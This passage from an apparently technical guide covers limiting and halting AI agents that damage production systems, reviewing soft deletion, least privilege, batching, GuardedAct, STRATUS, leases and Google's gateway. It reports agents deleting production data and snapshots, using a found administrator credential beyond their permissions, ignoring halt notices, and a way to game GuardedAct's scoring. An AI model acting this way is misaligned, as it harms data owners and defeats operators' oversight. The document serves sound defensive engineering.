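Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, hides data immediately but destroys it only after a waiting period. Before the PocketOS incident, Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo deleting a volume, but its API, which agents tend to use, deleted volumes immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help after losing a volume this way on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS deletion. Staff replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API.

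The window has to be longer than the time it takes to notice the deletion and cancel it. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have been ample, but a 480-second window like ClickHouse's would already have closed. Even two days can be too short for a project that nobody looks at over a long weekend. A customer in *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* asked for a restore after the 48 hours had passed, and Railway had nothing left to restore.

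Delayed deletion also protects only the layer that has it. Another customer, docrocket-mad, had lost a company's bookings and financial records to a command run inside the database, as described in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The volume was intact, so the safeguards that rescued PocketOS didn't apply. A delay also doesn't help if the agent can override it. ClickHouse, for instance, skips its 480-second delay if the command specifies immediate removal.

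Delayed deletion is awkward when an agent is trying to free disk space, because the disk stays full during the waiting period. The agent may conclude that its first deletion failed and delete something else. The operator can avoid this by showing the agent how much space the pending deletion will free.

Snapshots help only if the agent can't delete them. In February 2026, an agent working on DataTalks.Club's infrastructure deleted the production database together with its automated snapshots. Kaya and colleagues report that the data was restored a day later because AWS support held another snapshot internally. Restoring a snapshot also loses anything written after it was taken. An online shop that takes hourly snapshots would lose half an hour of orders on average. Replaying a log of later changes can recover most of those orders, provided the log is also out of the agent's reach.

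Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. It also takes snapshots that let the agent inspect what each command did and undo it. Agents detected and reversed the damage in eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as without YoloFS (99%) and interrupted the user less.

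A filesystem like this could have contained the damage from a script like the September one. It couldn't have stopped the PocketOS request, which did damage on another company's servers. It also can't undo the exposure once an agent has read a password, and 17% of the incidents and attacks that Zhong and colleagues studied were leaks of secrets.

Least privilege means giving an agent only the permissions its task needs. In the database experiment, how much this helped depended on which commands it removed. Most of the damage on Valkey, a data store, came from commands that wipe a whole database, and withholding them cut the share of trials that lost original rows from 11% to zero. On PostgreSQL, that share was 4.9% with and without the restrictions, because the recommended permissions still allow an agent to delete rows. When PostgreSQL blocked agents from emptying or dropping a table in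 the disk-space task, they deleted rows from the same table instead in 6 of 36 trials.

Restrictions can also fail if the agent finds a stronger credential. The researchers had planted an administrator's password in the data. Restricted agents saw it in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change that the task required but their own account didn't allow. The PocketOS agent got its token similarly. PocketOS had created the token to manage domain names, but Crane writes that every Railway token effectively had full powers. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious.

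Filtering commands by their text is a weaker substitute. Zhong and colleagues point out that an agent barred from the usual delete command can do the same thing with a line of Python. They counted 52 reports of filters failing because they checked the command's text rather than its effect.

Rate limits act on the second term of the formula. Limited to ten deletions a second, the September script would have needed 93 minutes to finish, and a halt after 108 seconds would have kept the loss to about 1,080 files. The limit has to count files or records rather than commands, because the PocketOS agent issued only one command.

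### Small batches with a check between them

Splitting a large job into batches spreads any damage over time, so a stop condition can limit it. Suppose an agent must convert 100,000 customer addresses to a new format, overwriting the old ones, and the conversion corrupts 2% of them. A program outside the agent's control reads each batch back before the next one starts. Each check takes 30 seconds, and the job stops if the check finds even one corrupted address.

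| Plan | Addresses corrupted, on average | Time spent on checks if nothing is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 at once | 2,000 | None |
| 100 batches of 1,000 | 20 | 50 minutes |
| 1,000 batches of 100 | 2.3 | 8.3 hours |
| Growing batches: 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, then the rest | 4 | 2 minutes |

Growing batches seem to offer by far the best tradeoff. The first ten addresses have an 18% chance of including a corrupted one, and the first 110 have an 89% chance. When the job reaches the batch of 10,000, the chance that the fault has gone unnoticed is negligible.

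This works only if the agent processes customers in random order. If the addresses it would corrupt all belong to the newest customers and it starts with the oldest, the first four batches will show no damage and the last will corrupt all 2,000 addresses. Even then, equal batches of 1,000 would limit the loss to about 1,000. If random order is impractical, the operator should cap the batch size.

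The check after each batch must also wait long enough for damage to show. If a simple error-rate rule that needs 108 seconds replaced the direct check of the records, the waits for the 100 equal batches would add up to three hours. For damage as slow to appear as the Google Music deletions, only a copy of the data made before the damage would help. Where a copy exists, the agent can also run the whole conversion on it first.

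### GuardedAct: simulating an action before taking it

Some actions can't be split or delayed, so another option is to simulate them. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, did this with GuardedAct, a system that vets repairs for a failing service. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from five types, which are restarting a service, draining it of traffic, shifting traffic elsewhere, limiting requests and restoring an earlier configuration. GuardedAct tries each proposal on a rough replica of the system, which replays the last five minutes of telemetry and simulates the next 60 seconds. It then calculates a blast radius:

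B = Σ w(s) × p(s)

The sum covers every service within three dependency links of the target. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p(s) is the fraction of the simulated minute that the service spends degraded. A service counts as degraded if its 99th-percentile response time rises by more than 50% or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. A score of B = 2 corresponds to degrading two of the busiest services for the whole minute.

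The next step combines the blast radius with a reversibility score r:

rollback confidence = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate actions for the same incident. The researchers set r for each type of action from 30 past recoveries: 0.90 for restoring a configuration, 0.45 for limiting requests, 0.30 for shifting traffic, 0.20 for draining and 0.10 for restarting. GuardedAct carries out an action if its rollback confidence is at least 0.6, and otherwise refers it to a person.

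Cai and colleagues tested this on a demonstration social network. They injected five kinds of fault, including memory leaks and bad configurations, 100 times each. Collateral damage is the share of previously unaffected services that were degraded after the repair.

| Method | Recovered within 5 minutes | Collateral damage | Average recovery time | Actions referred to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
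| Language model acts directly | 64.0% | 25.6% | 59.6 seconds | 0% |
| Fixed rule for each fault | 66.0% | 19.8% | 60.0 seconds | 0% |
| Language model limited to the five types | 78.0% | 14.2% | 52.6 seconds | 0% |
| GuardedAct | 87.4% | 5.2% | 61.4 seconds | 35% |

This is a large improvement, and it adds about nine seconds to recovery time. More than half of the fall in collateral damage, from 25.6% to 14.2%, came from limiting the model to five types of action, which is easy to do and needs no simulator. Some of the rest may have come from human review of 35% of the actions, since no other method had human help.

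Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 cut the rate of harm from 12% to below 2%, but recovery fell from 94% to 65% and referrals to people rose from 5% to 80%. The researchers recommend 0.55 to 0.70. In a separate test, removing the threshold altogether lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, which is odd because lowering it to 0.3 raised recovery. The two results are consistent only if a few very bad restarts and drains did most of the damage, because those are the only actions that a threshold of 0.3 can block.

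A more serious problem is that the score is relative to the other candidate actions. If a restart has a blast radius of 2 and is the worst action on the list, its rollback confidence is 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10, and GuardedAct refers it to a person. If the model also proposes an action with a blast radius of 5, the same restart scores 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64 and goes ahead, though it is just as dangerous as before. An agent could therefore get a harmful action approved by adding a worse one to the list.

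Restoring a configuration never scores below 0.90, so it passes at every threshold the researchers tried, even if the simulation shows it taking down the whole site. A harmless restart with no competitors scores only 0.10 if it has any measurable effect. An absolute limit on B, alongside the score, would fix the first problem. The researchers also warn that the replica can't reproduce everything that happens in production, and that an action may look safe in simulation but target the wrong service. STRATUS, another repair system, relies on undoing changes that make things worse, which would help with some of these errors.

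Neither approach would be enough for deletions. None of GuardedAct's five types is a deletion, and simply adding one would be dangerous. Deleting a backup slows nothing down in the next 60 seconds, so its blast radius would be zero. Its rollback confidence would then be 1, the highest possible score, even with a reversibility of zero. An operator adapting GuardedAct for an agent that can delete data should make recoverability a separate condition and refuse any deletion that would leave no recent copy, whatever its score.

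## Agents that repair a system already failing

Operators also send agents to repair services that are already broken, as Google does with its AI Operator. A fixed limit doesn't work for such an agent. Suppose a bad software release makes 20% of checkouts fail, which is 40 failed requests a second. The CUSUM tuned to an error rate of 0.5% would have fired long before anyone called the agent, so it would halt the agent before its first command. But if the operator switches the CUSUM off, nothing stops the agent from turning a partial outage into a total one.

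A sound repair can make things worse for a while. Restarting a server temporarily removes its capacity and interrupts the requests it was handling. Bindschaedler (2026), in *Rebooting Microreboot*, examined call records from the Chinese retailer Alibaba and found that restarting a single service affects a median of eight services, and at least 59 for the most connected 1%. A rule that halts the agent as soon as errors rise would interrupt many good repairs, sometimes while half of the servers are down.

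### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compares the failing system's condition with what it was just before the repair. It uses four agents. Two have read-only access and detect and diagnose failures. A mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and an undo agent can reverse it. An ordinary program, rather than a language model, controls which agent runs next.

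The comparison uses a severity score:

severity = w₁ × alerts firing + w₂ × service agreements violated + w₃ × unhealthy machines

The weights are positive numbers, and a total outage has infinite severity. With weights of 1, 3 and 5, for example, a system with four alerts, one violated agreement and one unhealthy machine has a severity of 12. Each repair attempt then proceeds as follows:

1. The mitigation agent takes a lock, so that no other agent can change the system.
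2. It records a checkpoint of the system's state and severity.
3. It runs at most 20 commands.
4. It measures the severity again. If the system hasn't crashed and the severity is no higher than at the checkpoint, the changes stay, which is called a commit.
5. Otherwise the undo agent reverses the commands, latest first, until the system is back at the checkpoint.

Steps 2 to 5 form a transaction, which in databases means a group of changes that either all take effect or are all undone.

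In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the agent drains a machine by moving its work elsewhere. The severity starts at 12, rises to 18 during the move, and ends at 9. A rule that checked after every command would halt the agent at 18, but STRATUS compares only the final 9 with the initial 12 and commits. In another example, the agent shuts down a service, installs a faulty version of its software and restarts it. The severity rises from 15 to 24 to 30. Because the severity ends higher than it started, the undo agent restores the old version, which returns the severity to 15.

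Chen and colleagues prove by induction that, between transactions, the severity never exceeds b, its level when STRATUS first detected the failure. The bound holds at the start by definition. Suppose it holds before some later step, which must be either a read or a transaction. A read leaves the severity unchanged, and a transaction that commits does not raise it. If a transaction fails, the undo agent restores the old state, whose severity was at most b. The bound therefore holds after every step.

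The agent can risk an ambitious repair because, if it fails, the agent can return to the checkpoint and try something else, up to nine times.

### How well it repairs

Chen and colleagues tested STRATUS on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of failures in running demonstration systems. They also removed parts of STRATUS to see what each contributed. The table shows the share of problems solved with GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

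| Version | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark's own agent | 46.2% | 9.2% |
| STRATUS | 69.2% | 50.0% |
| STRATUS without retries | 15.4% | 11.1% |
| STRATUS with retries but no undo | 23.1% | 50.0% |

Undo raised the number of AIOpsLab problems STRATUS solved from three to nine, but it made no difference on ITBench. Chen and colleagues explain that in eight of the 18 ITBench problems, the injected fault disappeared when the failing component restarted, so STRATUS could clear the alerts without repairing anything. The AIOpsLab result is therefore the better evidence for undo, but it comes from 13 problems and one favourable setting. When the researchers made the model's output more random, STRATUS solved between 33% and 56% of the same problems. It also took 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, while the benchmark's own agent took under four. The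 other models they tried, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, also date from 2024 and did much worse.

A larger test with newer models makes the advantage of undo look smaller. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) ran STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 90 problems, and it repaired 78.5% of them, more than any other agent. Claude Code, a general coding agent without STRATUS's transactions, repaired 75.6% with the same model. Clark, Su and colleagues credit undo-and-retry for STRATUS's result, but they didn't test STRATUS without it.

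Clark and colleagues then added noise, meaning brief faults unrelated to the main failure, such as a component that crashes and recovers. STRATUS fell to 61.1%, while Claude Code stayed at 76.3%. They report that STRATUS often ran out of time. The commit rule may have contributed. When an unrelated alert begins during a transaction, the severity rises and STRATUS reverses the repair, even if it was working.

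### Where the guarantee fails

The proof is sound, but it assumes that undo restores the checkpoint exactly. STRATUS tries to ensure this by refusing or replacing commands it can't reverse, for example by turning a file deletion into a move to a backup volume. Chen and colleagues point out that platforms such as Kubernetes, which manages the servers in their tests, keep adjusting a system to match a written description. Restoring the old description therefore reliably undoes many changes. They concede that this doesn't cover an application's own data or its interactions with outside systems, some of which need compensating actions instead. They also say that their rules may miss some destructive commands.

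Undoing changes exactly is especially hard when the agent doesn't know which of its commands took effect. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested this by letting a server carry out a change and then dropping the confirmation. An agent that sees only a timeout may send the command again. Plain retries produced duplicates, such as charging a customer twice, in 53% of trials. Keeping a local journal of commands only lowered the rate to 52%, because the journal couldn't show whether the unconfirmed change had happened.

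A unique key on each command did help, because it lets the server detect repeats. For a subscription renewal, this raised the recovery rate from 40% to 100%. But the key works only if the server checks it, which was the case in only three of the 12 tasks. The main experiment used two small language models, though Sah and colleagues found a similar gap in commercial models between doing a task and recovering from a fault.

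STRATUS's severity check also misses harm that takes time to show, because it runs as soon as the last command ends. With the delays worked out earlier, the faulty checkout edit would take 100 seconds to trigger an alarm, and by then STRATUS would have committed it. STRATUS sends test requests before it declares a failure resolved, but in Chen and colleagues' example this takes about ten seconds, which would catch a service that returns errors straight away but not a slow memory leak. Chen and colleagues argue that their rule guards against side effects that set off no immediate alert, but the severity score registers such an effect only if it violates a service agreement or makes a machine unhealthy.

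The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens inside a transaction. When the severity rises to 18 during the drain, customers still experience the extra failures. The cap of 20 commands limits this harm only loosely, because it doesn't limit time. Chen and colleagues chose 20 because success rates stopped improving after about 15 steps, not because they had measured how much harm 20 commands can do. If each command takes 15 seconds, a transaction lasts five minutes. With nine retries, the service could be worse than at the start for most of 50 minutes without violating the guarantee.

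The severity score counts alerts without considering their size. If an agent's change raises checkout errors from 20% to 60%, the same alert keeps firing and the same agreement stays violated, so the score does not rise and STRATUS commits the change. An operator who copies the method should use the number of failed requests instead, or at least add it to the score.

Finally, the proof assumes that the system changes only when an agent changes it. In a real outage, queues grow, traffic rises and other teams make their own repairs. STRATUS therefore reverses a sound repair if the outage happens to worsen during it, and can commit a harmful change if the outage happens to ease. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method doesn't handle several agents writing at once, but the lock also doesn't stop people or ordinary automation from making changes.

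### Choosing whether to act at all

STRATUS lets an agent act and evaluates the result afterwards. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on the decision to act. Its system chooses between attempting a repair, handing the incident to a person, waiting for more evidence and deliberately doing nothing. A resolved incident earns a reward of 1, a partial repair or a handover earns 0, and a failed or harmful repair incurs a penalty. The system learns from past incidents to maximise the reward while keeping the expected rate of false remediation, meaning repairs that fail or make things worse, below a limit, which was 10% in the main experiment.

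Before it compares rewards, the system rejects any repair that fails one of three checks:

- Blast radius: the share of services that the repair is likely to disturb.
- Irreversibility: the chance that a rollback would fail.
- Uncertainty: how far five models disagree about the likely result.

Each check has its own threshold because a single score can hide a serious risk. In Dai and colleagues' example, restarting a database and clearing a cache both have a 70% chance of success. But the restart has a blast radius of 0.70 and a 25% chance of a successful rollback, compared with 0.10 and 98% for clearing the cache. These figures are estimated from past incidents rather than from simulations like those Cai and colleagues used in GuardedAct.

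In one test, a network fault cut off a payment service. A restart was the repair that best matched the fault, but it could have corrupted payments in progress. The restart's irreversibility score of 0.59 exceeded the threshold of 0.55, so the system drained the service's connections instead, and the incident ended in 52 seconds.

Dai and colleagues injected 11 kinds of fault into Train Ticket, a demonstration booking site with 41 services. They compared their system with a runbook, a fixed list matching each fault to a repair.

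| Measure | Runbook | Dai and colleagues' system |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents resolved | 76.1% | 78.6% |
| False remediation | 18.3% | 11.2% |
| Handed to a person | 0% | 36.5% |
| Average recovery time | 138 seconds | 126 seconds |

Much of the improvement seems to come from acting less often. Incidents that people resolve after a handover count as successes. If the 11.2% is a share of all decisions, as the researchers' definition of the limit suggests, then about 18% of the decisions that weren't handovers ended in false remediation, nearly the same as for the runbook. The system still seems better than the alternatives at picking which incidents to hand over. When all of them handed over about 34%, its false remediation rate was 11.4%, against 13.8% to 14.8% for the others.

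The rate of false remediation also exceeded its limit, reaching 11.2% when the limit was 10% and 7.8% when it was 5%. Dai and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, because nobody can verify that past incidents cover every future situation. The past incidents they used also came from a simulated operator, not real engineers.

The most worrying feature is that the system hands over fewer incidents when on-call engineers are busy. It handed over 27.8% of incidents when they were at half load and only 2.8% at 80%. This spares them interruptions, but engineers are probably busiest during large outages, when a wrong repair can do the most damage. The agent would be safer if it waited, or made only easily reversed repairs, when nobody is free to take over.

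### Comparing the agent with no agent

Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, tested what agents do during many overlapping failures. They injected about 60 faults in an hour into each of three demonstration sites and let an agent examine the site every two minutes. They tried ten methods, nine of them with each of two inexpensive models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. One of their measures is intervention risk:

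intervention risk = (actions outside the affected services + forbidden actions attempted) ÷ (actions carried out + forbidden actions attempted)

If an agent carries out ten actions, two of them on services unrelated to the incident, and also attempts one forbidden action, its intervention risk is 3 ÷ 11, or 27%.

Another measure, the degradation level, compares the harm to users with the harm in a run that has the same faults but no agent. Harm is measured by counting requests that fail or take longer than 2.5 seconds. If there are 300 such requests with the agent and 240 without it, the level is 125%, which means the agent made things worse for users.

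In seven of the 19 combinations of method and model, the degradation level was above 100%. The worst result was 150.5%, from an agent that made one plan per visit from the alerts and recent telemetry, yet its intervention risk was only 1.5%. Another agent had an intervention risk of 21.7% and a degradation level of 86.9%. Acting on the right service evidently doesn't protect users if the remedy is wrong. Intervention risk is useful for checking whether an agent stays within its remit, but the degradation level is a much better basis for a stop condition.

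But the degradation figures vary a lot by chance. One agent took no actions, and its levels were 92.8% and 98.6% with the two models. Another took only five actions in three runs and had a level of 124.3%. Those five actions may have been very harmful, but Tian and colleagues compared each run with only one recording without an agent, so part of the difference could easily be chance. A level of 103% is therefore no evidence of harm, though 150% is harder to explain by chance.

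No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active, although each fault lasted only 4 to 12 minutes. One agent repaired half of the faults when there were only five, they lasted until the end of the run, and the agent had nothing else to do. Neither model was among the most capable available, so stronger ones may do better. Even so, an operator should expect some of an agent's repairs in a large outage to fail, and should limit how much harm each attempt can do.

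### A rule for outages

An operator can't replay a live outage without the agent, so they have to estimate what would have happened if it hadn't acted. The simplest estimate is that the outage would have continued at the same level. In Bindschaedler's experiments, which use this idea, an action counts as harmful if the error rate or response time gets more than 10% worse than its average over the minute before the agent's first action, and stays that way for more than 30 seconds. The first five seconds after an action don't count.

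By this definition, an agent with unrestricted commands did harm in 90% of 30 incidents. Agents limited to seven kinds of action, such as restarting a service or restoring a configuration, did no harm in 80 incidents on the same demonstration site. A separate program checked each of their plans before carrying it out. Bindschaedler notes that such limits could be combined with STRATUS's undo, which can reverse some of the harm that the limits don't prevent.

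As a live stop condition, the definition needs a few additions. It sets no limit on how bad things may get within the 30 seconds, and an agent could cause a 29-second disruption again and again. For the checkout service with 20% of requests failing, a fuller rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Setting | When the agent halts |
|---|---|---|
| Relative baseline | The average error rate in the minute before the agent's first change, here 20% | See the next two rows |
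| Temporary rise | Up to 15 percentage points above the baseline, for at most 60 seconds | Errors pass 35%, or stay above 22% for more than 60 seconds |
| Absolute ceiling | 50%, whatever the baseline | Errors reach 50% |

The 22% figure allows for random variation. The service receives 12,000 requests a minute, so if the true error rate is 20%, the measured rate typically varies by about 0.4 percentage points from one minute to the next. If failures come in bursts, the margin has to be wider.

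The baseline error rate should fall when the service improves, but never rise. Suppose the agent cuts errors from 20% to 1%, and its next change pushes them back up to 18%. Against the original baseline of 20%, that would still look like an improvement. Setting the baseline to the lowest error rate in any full minute since the agent started would catch the increase.

The size of the temporary rise should depend on how many failures the repair would prevent. A rise of 15 percentage points for 60 seconds comes to 1,800 extra failed requests. A repair that ends the outage prevents 40 failures a second, so it makes up for them in 45 seconds. But ten failed attempts could cause 18,000 extra failures. The operator should therefore also set a limit for the whole incident, such as 3,600 extra failures, after which the agent has to hand over to a person.

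Monitoring delays let extra failures continue past the written limit. With the 50 seconds of delay worked out earlier, a 60-second limit can allow almost two minutes of extra failures. An operator who can't accept that has to shorten the limit or speed up the monitoring. Because of the same delays, the agent should wait at least 100 seconds after its last command before it treats the repair as successful. The operator should keep the checkpoint for longer than that in case slower damage appears.

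Under this rule, an agent that restarts servers a few at a time can push the error rate to 30% for 40 seconds and continue. An agent that installs a faulty version and drives the error rate to 60% triggers a halt as soon as the monitor registers the increase. An agent that leaves the error rate at 24% is halted after a minute, whereas STRATUS's count of alerts might never trigger a halt in that case.

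The rule works less well when the outage is getting worse by itself, because it counts the whole increase in errors as damage by the agent. Stopping a good repair by mistake also does more harm than usual, because another 2,400 checkouts fail with each minute of the outage. Where possible, the agent should repair a few of the failing servers first, so that the rest can serve as a control group. If errors rise from 20% to 30% on the untouched servers but fall to 5% on the repaired ones, the repair is working and should continue.

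In a total outage, the error rate is already above the ceiling and can't rise further, so the operator has to watch things that can still get worse, such as stored orders, backups and services that are still healthy. Harm to any of these should halt the agent at once, with no temporary allowance. With those limits in place, if every checkout is failing, the agent can reasonably restart servers or restore an earlier configuration, but a person should approve anything that touches the order database.

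## Carrying out the stop and deciding when to resume

When a measurement crosses its limit, the operator has to cut the agent off in one of four places, and each option leaves some activity running.

| Where the stop acts | What it halts | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | Whatever the agent chooses to halt | Everything, if the agent ignores it |
| The agent's process | The agent's next decision | Programs it started and requests it has already sent |
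| Its credentials | New requests that use them, from any program | Local programs, some open connections, and anything using another credential |
| A gateway in front of production | Every change that must pass through it | Changes that take another route |

A gateway is the most useful of the four, but only if production accepts changes from nowhere else. The token that the PocketOS agent found would have let it bypass any gateway. For the checkout service, the stop condition should close the gateway, revoke the credentials and pause the process at the same time, because each can block some actions that the others miss.

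### Asking the agent to stop

A message telling the agent to stop is the easiest stop mechanism to build. Munirathinam (2026) tested how often this works in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* Agents running on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini carried out a routine health check on a server, one command at a time. After the first or second command, they received a notice instructing automated agents to stop and issue no further commands. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 trials and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

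None of the 40 agents stopped. On average they ran about 2.5 more commands, which was essentially the rest of the job. All 20 agents that received the notice in the conversation mentioned it, but only after finishing the work, and those that received it in a command's output never mentioned it.

Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 trials of the same task, while GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. The order reversed when a notice at login told agents to stay out of the server altogether. Gemini then withdrew in 11 of 20 trials and GPT-4o-mini in all 20. An operator who wanted to rely on messages would have to test each model with each kind of notice, and repeat the tests whenever the model changed.

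An agent also has a good reason to ignore such a notice. Attackers hide instructions in the text that agents read, so if an agent obeyed every halt notice in a command's output, anyone who can write to a log could stop it.

Munirathinam then wrapped the agent's tool calls in a program that read every result and ended the run as soon as the halt notice appeared. The program stopped all 120 trials with a notice, across six models, and ended none of the 60 runs without one. When the same models received the notice without the program, they stopped in 28 of 120 trials, and 20 of those 28 were Gemini's. Munirathinam points out that the design guaranteed the perfect score, so the test is useful as evidence that the program worked with six real models, including when they made several tool calls at once.

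It is still worth sending the agent a message after the stop takes effect, because an agent whose requests suddenly fail may treat the failure as a fault to work around. The PocketOS agent deleted a volume after treating a failure this way.

### Permission that runs out

Revoking an agent's access works only if the order reaches the system that enforces it, and a network fault can block the order. The alternative is a lease, a short-lived permission that lapses unless it is renewed.

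Metere (2026), in *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents*, tested leases in supercomputer software made by Metere's own company. Each agent regularly sends a signed message, called a heartbeat, and receives a lease in return if at least three of four coordinator programs agree. A supervisor program wrapped around the agent checks the lease ten times a second and pauses the agent if the lease has lapsed.

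In the main test, 16 agents were running molecular simulations with 10-second leases when Metere killed two of the coordinators. All 16 agents paused 7.8 to 7.9 seconds later, along with the four simulations in progress. They paused before the full 10 seconds because each lease runs from the moment the agent sent its heartbeat, less a safety margin. The agents resumed about two seconds after the coordinators restarted.

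This was a single test on one workstation, and the agents lost their leases because the coordinators failed, not because of any damage. But the method would be easy to adapt by having the coordinators refuse to renew a lease once a stop condition is met. With the checkout edit causing four failed requests a second, an eight-second wait would allow about 32 more failed requests. A shorter lease would reduce that number, but a brief network fault would then halt every agent. In one of Metere's early runs, a new coordinator joined before it was ready, and the whole system stopped until it was ready.

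Metere's experience also shows that stopping the agent's own process isn't enough. The simulations ran in a separate session, so a signal to the agent's process group would have paused the agent but left its simulation running. In one early version, 15 simulation processes kept running after the supervisors that should have controlled them had exited. The supervisor now finds every program descended from the agent and signals them all, which would have caught the September script that deleted 48,218 files. The supervisor can't recall a request that has already left the machine. In the main test, one request sent to the language model before the pause still completed.

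### Google's gateway

Google combines a gateway with rules about how much an agent may do alone. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe a repair by AI Operator roughly as follows:

1. AI Operator receives an alert, investigates several possible causes in parallel and selects a repair.
2. It sends the request to a gateway called Actus, because it can't change production directly. Actus offers a filtered list of permitted tools and turns the request into a concrete plan.
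3. Actus runs pre-flight checks. It does a dry run, confirms that the repair relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions in progress that might conflict.
4. If the checks pass, Actus carries out the plan or asks an engineer to approve it, depending on the agent's level of autonomy.
5. Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to see whether the repair succeeded.

Google defines five levels of autonomy, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent manages a whole incident. AI Operator works at L2, where an engineer must approve each critical operation, and L3, where the agent repairs minor incidents alone. If an agent asks to act at L3 but Actus finds a high risk score or an abnormal state in production, Actus downgrades the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer.

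The score accounts for the error budget, other incidents, deployments in progress and the time of day. Draining a group of servers may be safe on a quiet night but dangerous during a region's peak traffic.

The downgrade seems like a very good idea because it keeps the agent's diagnosis and removes only its power to act on it. Dai and colleagues' system took the opposite approach and referred fewer incidents to engineers when they were busy. But a large outage makes production abnormal almost everywhere, so the downgrade could send engineers many approval requests when they have the least time for them.

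In an emergency, engineers can use a "Red Button" to pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or revoke L3 permission across the company. Agents can still investigate and propose repairs after losing L3 permission.

A damage-based stop condition could trigger the Red Button automatically. But halting every agent at Google because one broke a single service would be excessive, so an operator who copies the design also needs buttons limited to one agent or one service. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but they don't report how often Actus downgrades a request, how often anyone has pressed the Red Button or how quickly it works.

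They also want agents to use only tools that can't take down production on their own, no matter who calls them. This is the right aim, but PocketOS's hosting provider shows how easily a dangerous command can remain in an otherwise ordinary interface.

### Slowing, restricting, pausing and terminating

Not every alarm justifies shutting an agent down. The operator can match the response to the evidence.

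| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the agent to, say, one change every ten minutes | Errors are rising but still below the limit | One change can still do great harm |
| Make it read-only | There is damage, but the cause is unclear | The agent can still copy data |
| Pause it | The agent is probably doing damage, and its work may be worth continuing | It may hold locks while it waits |
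| Terminate it | It has tampered with its monitoring, used stolen credentials or ignored a pause | Its memory and unfinished work may be lost |

Metere's supervisor follows part of this scheme. By default it pauses an agent whose lease has lapsed and kills one whose hardware reports tampering. But the operator shouldn't have to go through the table one row at a time. If checkout errors jump from 0.05% to 2% just after an edit, the operator should go straight to pausing the agent, and terminate it if the pause doesn't take effect within a few seconds.

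Speed limits have to be enforced at the gateway. Munirathinam also asked agents, in a notice, to slow down and found no measurable effect. This is weak evidence against notices, because the task gave agents little to slow down. Without any notice, Gemini needed only one command in 19 of 20 trials.

Lost telemetry should normally halt new actions even when nothing appears to be wrong. If the checkout service's error counts disappear for ten minutes, an agent that acts every five seconds can make 120 changes that nobody can evaluate. Halting it loses ten minutes of work. A short grace period avoids halting over a single late reading. If readings arrive every ten seconds, the gateway could halt the agent after three are missed, by which time it would have made about six changes.

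The main exception is an action already under way, because interrupting it may do more harm than finishing it.

### When halting is dangerous

On 5 July 2013, a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. As Perez recounts, the hand brakes were too weak to hold the train alone, and the air brakes needed a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut down the engine, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, the train rolled into the town, and 47 people died. The train had been stationary for hours, but it was never in a safe state, meaning one in which a system can be left without further harm.

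Stopping an agent partway through a data migration can leave records in an inconsistent state. Suppose an agent is moving a million orders to a new database in batches of 10,000. It copies a batch, checks it, and then tells the checkout service to use the new copies. Halting between batches leaves every order with one known location, but halting during a batch can leave up to 10,000 orders only partly copied, and a customer who changes one of them may update the wrong version.

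Pausing the agent can be worse than terminating it. If the agent has locked the orders table, a pause keeps the lock in place, and at 200 requests a second, 12,000 checkouts get stuck in the first minute. If the agent's connection closes instead, the database normally cancels the unfinished transaction and releases the lock.

Before a long job begins, the operator should therefore list its safe stopping points and the longest time it can take to reach the next one. If each batch takes 20 seconds, finishing the current one while the checkout edit is causing damage allows up to 78 more requests to fail. Those failures are worth accepting to leave the orders in a known state. If the migration itself is corrupting orders, it should halt at once, and somebody has to sort out the partial batch by hand.

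An agent that may be malfunctioning shouldn't decide how to finish the batch. An ordinary program can run the remaining steps from a list written beforehand, while the gateway blocks everything else. Metere's software has a related feature that lets a program check whether its lease is still valid before it takes an irreversible step, so it can stop at a sensible point and avoid being interrupted in the middle of a write.

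### Rollback, compensation and retries

Stopping the agent leaves its changes in place. Some can be rolled back, and others need compensation, such as a refund for a wrong charge. Rollback and compensation also change the live system, so they can cause more damage.

In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock market. The eighth still had old code, which a reused setting switched back on, and it began sending large numbers of unwanted orders. The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight's engineers responded by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This switched on the old code there too, which increased the number of unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. If the engineers had first cut off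 all eight servers from the market, a wrong guess about the cause would have cost far less.

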